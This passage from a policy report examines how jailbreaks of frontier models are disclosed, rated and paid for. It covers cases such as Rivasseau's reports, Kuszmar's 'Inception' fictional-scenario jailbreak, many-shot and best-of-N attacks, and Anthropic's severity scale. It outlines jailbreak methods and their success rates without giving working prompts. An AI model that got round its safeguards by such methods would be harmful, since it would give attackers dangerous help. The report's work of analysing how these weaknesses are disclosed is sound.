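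Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user safety address in April and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful feedback. He found no other way to report a jailbreak, so he contacted individual Anthropic researchers whose email addresses appeared on their papers. One answered, and Rivasseau sent them a detailed report on two Claude models, which the researcher promised to pass to the right teams.

OpenAI responded much better. Rivasseau filled in its reporting form on 20 May and heard back within days. He sent a full transcript and an explanation of the problem to the support staff, who thanked him and forwarded his findings to the teams responsible. He also reported the attack to Google twice on 20 May, through Gemini's reporting tool, and got no reply.

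Anthropic thus had about five months between the first email and the paper, and the other two companies had about four. All three had more notice than the minimum the UK institute had given. But notice is only useful if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and at Anthropic that apparently depended on one employee reading an unexpected email.

Rivasseau had recommended one restriction on the options customers can set, as the easiest way to stop the attack in its current form. Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Anthropic model with that restriction. He wrote that he "would like to believe" his report had played a role, but couldn't tell.

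The timing fits either answer. Rivasseau seems to have reached the Anthropic researcher only after his second email on 20 May, less than three weeks before the launch. A company could change one option in that time. But he noticed that the industry was already moving towards the same restriction, so Anthropic may have planned it long before. Its internal records would show when it made the decision and whether anybody mentioned the report. The harmful answers from the Gemini model he had tested had also become shorter by 5 June, and the cause is just as unclear.

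Anthropic may have had a sensible reason for giving the report low priority. The attack worked best on Claude Sonnet 4, which the company was about to retire. It succeeded in four of five attempts on the newer Sonnet 4.5, but the answers contained little detail and often broke off, and Rivasseau calls that result more of a proof of concept than a usable attack. Five attempts are also too few for a reliable success rate. But this doesn't explain why he got no proper reply, since Anthropic could have told him that it considered the finding minor. The reporting route it opened after the Fable 5 suspension might not have helped, because it covered only cyber jailbreaks.

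Rivasseau explained the general procedure in his paper but withheld his code, which he said would be safe to publish once defences had made it useless. This rule is cautious but hard to follow when two of the three companies give no clear sign of whether they have fixed anything.

### A weakness that Anthropic had marked "resolved"

A jailbreak may still work after the company has marked it as resolved. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, a security researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

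The researcher had worked with people at CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University group that helps researchers and companies coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 he described seven jailbreaks, including the two that worked on Claude. The Greek article links to a piece in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The news site AInauten gives the piece's title as *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* and identifies the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. It reports that he wants companies to slow down deployment and be more open, and wants large-scale safety research before society relies further on these models.

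A weakness called Inception had been public since April 2025. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes how a fictional scenario can be used to get past the safeguards of several companies' models. CERT/CC considered the problem low severity on its own, reported that companies had changed their services, and credited Kuszmar with the discovery. The shared name and finder suggest that the Greek article describes the same weakness or a closely related one. If so, the weakness had been public for about 19 months when the article appeared in December 2026.

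The complaint is weaker evidence than the other cases because it is Kuszmar's own account, and the Greek article carries the byline "newsbot". Anthropic may have an explanation that would change how the complaint looks. Checking the complaint would require the dated reports, Anthropic's replies and a record of how often the prompts worked before and after the supposed fix.

That last record is particularly important because the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If Anthropic had made Inception fail 99% of the time, roughly the rate it claimed for the Amazon technique, somebody who tried it 50 times would still have about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^50). So Kuszmar could be right that the jailbreak still works even if Anthropic had made it work much less often.

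Anthropic could equally have made an honest mistake. In the best-of-N tests, text prompts that had worked once worked again only 30% of the time on average. A prompt with that success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row (0.7³), so a company that tested it three times might close the report without having fixed anything. Calling a jailbreak "resolved" means little unless the company also reports the success rate and how many times it tried the prompt.

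Kuszmar also argues that even a very basic blocklist would have stopped the jailbreak. It probably would have caught the exact prompts he had reported, but it would have done much less against reworded versions. Anthropic might therefore reasonably have preferred a broader fix that worked less reliably on any single prompt. Anthropic looks worse if the original prompts still worked on most attempts.

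### How these disclosures compare with the developers' own papers

| Case | Notice before publication or government action | Who judged severity | Detail withheld | Fix shown | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Confidential briefings to other developers and academics | Anthropic and its co-authors | Data, code and some settings | Warning text that cut success from 61% to 2% in one test | Named authors, mostly at Anthropic |
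| Best-of-N jailbreaking, 2024 | Warning through the Frontier Model Forum | The research team, including three Anthropic staff | Little; the team released its code | None | Named authors, mostly outside Anthropic |
| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | Unclear; the controls took effect at once | The US government, then Anthropic in a joint review | Most of the report | New classifier, with over 99% of attempts blocked | Anthropic named Amazon's researchers as a group |
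| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | At least six weeks | The institute, with confirmation from both companies | Code, working attack text and parts of the method | None finished; both companies were working on defences | Named authors; both companies confirmed that the attack was new |
| Rivasseau, September 2026 | About five months for Anthropic, four for the others | No public judgment by any company | Code | A later change at Anthropic, cause unknown | Private thanks from OpenAI |
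| Kuszmar's complaint, December 2026 | Report to Anthropic, date unclear | CERT/CC, for the 2025 weakness of the same name | Unclear | "Resolved", according to Anthropic; still working, according to Kuszmar | Named by CERT/CC in 2025 |

Of these finders, only the many-shot researchers tested fixes on Claude itself and published the results with the attack. The UK institute came closest to doing the same because the companies cooperated with it. Rivasseau recommended a fix but couldn't find out whether Anthropic had adopted it because of his recommendation, and Kuszmar could only retry his prompts.

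Publishing in-house also makes it easier for a company to get the credit. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* presents many-shot jailbreaking as a new technique that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. A reader could easily miss the 2023 academic version and think Anthropic had invented the technique. An outsider who reports a weakness privately may get no public credit, and an early-career researcher has more to lose from that than Amazon does.

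The outsiders, however, provided better evidence about products in use at the time. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5 within days of its release, and the UK institute tested classifiers that were protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. Most of the detailed results in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by contrast, were for an outgoing model.

Anthropic's response seems to have depended on who reported the weakness. It worked closely with two governments, while Rivasseau had to look for email addresses and Kuszmar says he got no answer. But the UK institute also had a much stronger attack than Rivasseau, and the US government had the power to stop Anthropic from selling its models, so we can't tell from these cases how much a finder's standing matters by itself. Anthropic and HackerOne could use their own records to compare how quickly Anthropic answers similar reports from well-known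 institutions and from people it doesn't know.

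## Who decides which weaknesses count?

Developers have a lot of influence over what counts as a serious jailbreak. They write the policies on what a model should refuse, choose the questions an attack must answer to earn a bounty, and have started drafting scales for rating severity. Outsiders also influence this. A mostly academic team made universal jailbreaks a research topic in 2023, and in 2026 the US government treated a bypass as an emergency even though Anthropic considered it minor.

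Saying that developers set the agenda means that their papers, bounties and scales led other people to study some weaknesses and neglect others. This is a stronger claim than saying that they have influence, and the bounties are the best evidence for it.

### Policies and test requests

Developers affect what counts as a jailbreak before anyone runs a test. If a company never taught its model to refuse something harmful, a user who asks for it and gets it hasn't jailbroken the model. Researchers also use developers' judgments about what is harmful when they choose test questions. Wei and colleagues took one of their 2023 test sets from developers' red-teaming, and many of the questions in "Many-shot Jailbreaking" asked for things that developers' usage policies forbid.

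In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It has four categories:

- Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic tries to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals also do, such as breaking into a system to test it. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to check who is asking.
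- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- Benign use includes debugging and repairing known flaws. Anthropic does not intend to block it.

The list excludes some harms, such as theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic covers some such subjects with separate classifiers. The list also depends on what other companies' models can do. A request to find a certain kind of software flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 can find it, but becomes low-risk once other widely available models can too.

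The choice of test can make the same model look weak or strong. OpenAI reports that, on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. But *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the non-profit, reports no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol after 1,500 attacks. These results don't conflict, because OpenAI counted single requests and presented the figures as progress in the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked across most of a subject.

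### Three meanings of "universal"

Companies and outside testers agree that universal jailbreaks matter most, but they define them differently. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines one as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the user asks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required one prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

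An attack that got answers to four of OpenAI's five questions would have earned at most a partial award, but FAR.AI accepts an 80% success rate. Best-of-N jailbreaking would have failed OpenAI's test because it needs a separate search for each request, though it might have met Anthropic's broader definition.

Focusing on universal jailbreaks makes sense when the harm takes many steps. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use. The argument is much weaker for harms that take only one answer, such as a convincing piece of disinformation or a threatening letter. A narrow jailbreak that many people use could do a lot of damage there without qualifying for a bounty.

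### What the bounties pay for

Anthropic's main bounty narrowed as the rewards rose. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a later round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks involving the same weapons. The March 2026 rules offer up to $35,000, and all the test questions are about biology.

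OpenAI's programme is similar. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward.

| | Anthropic, rules of March 2026 | OpenAI, rules of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biological threats | Biological threats |
| Target | A universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to Anthropic's questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's preset challenge |
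| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Partial success | A sliding scale, based on an internal grading guide | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| Participants | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| Confidentiality | A non-disclosure agreement | A non-disclosure agreement |

Both companies write the questions, grade the answers and choose the participants. Anthropic says it judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion". But it gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, so they can test what customers use.

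The public bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 excludes jailbreaks. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. Getting a model to use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine doesn't qualify.

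OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some serious weaknesses. An attack that works 10% of the time would fall below the threshold, yet if an attacker emailed it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 100 of them would be victims.

None of these programmes has a category for discrimination or for deception in general, both of which Anthropic tested in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. The companies may well study such harms privately, and they have good reason to spend most of their bounty money on jailbreaks related to weapons that could kill large numbers of people. But a freelance researcher who needs the money has a strong reason to work on biology.

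### What participants can say afterwards

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that it exists and that they took part. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, the models they tested or any jailbreaks they found, even ones that have been fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish anything they submit. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

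A participant in the biology bounty would have to ask Anthropic for permission before reporting a jailbreak to a competitor, even though the same jailbreak might work on the competitor's model. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice about other flaws, since its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each company.

The agreement also treats the text of a working attack the same as the fact that a fix took six months, although only the attack text could help somebody build a weapon.

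### A study that needed the private reports

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu, Zihan Wang, Xuchan Bao and Jerry Wei of Anthropic, lists 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, six from academic papers, five from red-teaming organisations and one from a social media post. The other is the UK AI Security Institute's boundary point attack. The paper describes the red-teaming organisations as the British and American government institutes.

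Researchers wanted to know how much a jailbreak damages a model's answers. Souly and colleagues had found in 2024 that jailbroken models tend to become less capable, and later researchers called this loss the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were always high, a company could worry less about successful attacks, because the attacker would get poor help.

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax with harmless biology questions. They put each question to a model plainly, then put it again inside each jailbreak, and compared the share of correct answers:

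loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

A fall from 80% to 60% correct is a relative loss of 25%. The researchers tested each jailbreak with ten versions of the surrounding instructions, for example adding a request to reason step by step, and kept the best result because a real attacker would do the same.

When jailbroken, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% in performance over five sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.6, using maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%, and it still did better on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. So an attacker could get better help from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model answering freely.

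Much of the improvement probably comes from being better at reading disguised text. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode the request, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions that tested memory, with average losses across the models of 21.8% on the hardest reasoning set and 12.0% on the set that required the least reasoning. The UK institute's attack, which leaves the question readable, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

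Souly and colleagues were right that jailbreaks made the models of 2024 less useful, but newer models may not lose as much. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the documents that argue a system is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making a strong model much less useful.

All five question sets are multiple choice, so a confused model can still guess correctly, which probably makes the loss look smaller. In an early test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. That suggests the loss may remain high for the work a determined attacker would most want done. The study also covers only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers.

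Anthropic withheld the full text of the 20 jailbreaks from the bounty and the government testers, so an outsider could repeat the test only with the six academic jailbreaks and the one from social media. The people who wrote the 15 bounty submissions could not have published this comparison either, because each had only their own work and needed Anthropic's consent to discuss it.

This study is also the clearest evidence for the claim that bounties influence what researchers study. Zhu and colleagues say they chose biology questions because many of their jailbreaks had targeted safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's bounty had paid people to attack those safeguards. The bounty's subject thus influenced which jailbreaks Anthropic collected, and the collection influenced what its researchers measured. Showing that bounties also changed what academics study would require similar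 evidence from universities.

But the results were unflattering despite this control over the evidence. The paper tells governments and companies to take jailbreaks of Anthropic's best models more seriously, and reports that one attack almost always got past its classifiers.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, so developers didn't know which reports to handle first and governments didn't know when to step in. On 2 July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

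A jailbreak gets a score on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
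- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker knows it. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

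Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak would be more dangerous combined with another known one. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

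For example, suppose a technique gives attackers moderate help with several kinds of hacking and usually works right away. A specialist team spent months finding it and told only the developer. Assume every criterion is scored from 0 to 4, as capability gain is.

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team keeps it confidential | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Total of 8 |
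| Somebody publishes it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Total of 12 |
| Other widely available tools can now do the same | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would count for nothing now because every scanner detects the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

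Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that gives experts extraordinary help but scores 0 on everything else gets a 4, the same as one that scores 1 on each criterion. Most people would worry much more about the first. Anthropic's rule that reviewers can raise a level deals with this, but the ratings of the most dangerous narrow cases then depend on the reviewers' judgment.

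The discoverability score also affects researchers who want to publish. It makes sense to treat a public jailbreak as more urgent, because more people can use it. But a researcher who publishes after a company ignores their report would raise the jailbreak's rating, and the company could then blame them for the increase.

### Who does the scoring

Anthropic invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its own review, and proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. Its draft doesn't assign the scoring to an independent body. Amazon and Google, which both sell access to Claude, are among the companies helping to write the standard.

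The most important judgment is what to compare the jailbroken model with. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic picked the comparison models, ran the tests and concluded that weaker models could do the same work. If that is right, the bypass added little or no capability and would probably rate CJS-0 or slightly higher. Anthropic had just made this argument to the government, and the scale turned it into a general rule. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, but described the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

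The comparison also lets the least careful developer set the standard. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a working one costing about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An attacker who can cheaply break one model gains little by breaking another with the same abilities, so a jailbreak of the second could score very low on capability gain. That score would accurately describe the attacker's choices but would be a bad way to judge whether the second company's safeguards worked.

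Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it rates also maintain it. CVSS is the common system for scoring software flaws, and it partly inspired Anthropic's scale. The article favors having the scale maintained by a group such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and has its own scoring system for AI. The founding members of that OWASP project include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would bring in more outsiders, including people from US government agencies, but the companies would still be involved.

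Resilient Cyber also makes the more practical objection that a score for the technique alone is the same whether the jailbreak works on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, though the risks are very different. CVSS had a similar problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and adopted a method that considers how a flaw affects a particular organisation.

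### Competing scales

On 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its own criteria for jailbreaks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it.

By November the Frontier Model Forum had released a third scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Kumari's *Explained* lists all four as current members, with Google DeepMind representing Google. The scale scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

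| What the scale measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
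| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Depth |

The similarity between Anthropic's scale and the Forum's is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it could also come from shared members or from CVSS. CNAS independently developed much the same criteria and also gives a low rating to abilities already available elsewhere. That suggests Anthropic's main criterion is reasonable, even though it favoured the company in June.

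The CNAS scale gives more weight to depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent's multi-step task. This would capture some of the difference that worries Resilient Cyber. The Forum says that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and that the company should handle it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

All three scales either cover only cyberattacks or concentrate on national security. A jailbreak that reliably produces racist abuse could be public, easy to use and effective on every model, and still have no meaningful place on Anthropic's scale or the Forum's.

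### Weaknesses that companies did not choose

When Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, it told competitors and the public that long context windows, a selling point at the time, made safety training easier to defeat. Developers would avoid drawing attention to weaknesses in features they sell if they controlled the agenda completely.

Outsiders have also drawn attention to weaknesses in product features. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that spending a few cents on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service could remove a model's refusals. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards as well as its leaderboard, so it judges companies by a threshold it chose. But it covers roughly the same weapons and cyber risks as the companies' programmes. Either the companies' priorities have spread to outside testers, or both groups have separately recognised that these are the worst harms. The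 second explanation is simpler, and people in government and academia worried about such weapons long before language models existed.

Governments have the most power to overrule a company's judgment. The export controls on Fable 5 made Anthropic build a classifier against a bypass it considered minor. Academics can publish, but they can't take a product off the market, and Google did not reply to the reports Rivasseau sent it in 2026. A company can therefore most easily leave a weakness unfixed when it worries academics but neither governments nor customers.

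### Silence and absence

Some weaknesses are known only through a passing mention. OpenAI writes that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve the safeguards for GPT-5.6, but it does not describe them in that account. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that all reported jailbreaks were minor. Both accounts can be true, but outsiders would need details of the institute's jailbreak to judge whether "minor" was a fair description.

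Companies publish even less about how often their monitoring misses an attack. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among the aims of its biology bounty, but participants must keep what they learn about those systems confidential. However, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 warning that a model may behave differently with actual users than in tests that send it one prompt or count its refusals. Kumari adds that companies still do much of the testing internally.

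A company's silence about a weakness is stronger evidence that its model doesn't have it if the company would usually publish such a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness. If the company would publish it 90% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If the company would publish it only 10% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). The second case is probably closer to the truth for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, since even the people who find them have agreed to keep quiet.

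An independent search is better evidence than a lack of reports, but it covers only the attacks the testers try. FAR.AI built its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The UK institute's experts had found some kind of jailbreak for the same model within hours.

Companies could help without giving anything to attackers by publishing the number, subjects and ratings of the reports they receive, and how long the fixes took. Zhu and colleagues have already listed the source and general type of 28 jailbreaks while withholding the working text. Such figures would still undercount harms that no bounty covers, because fewer people look for a weakness when nobody pays for it.
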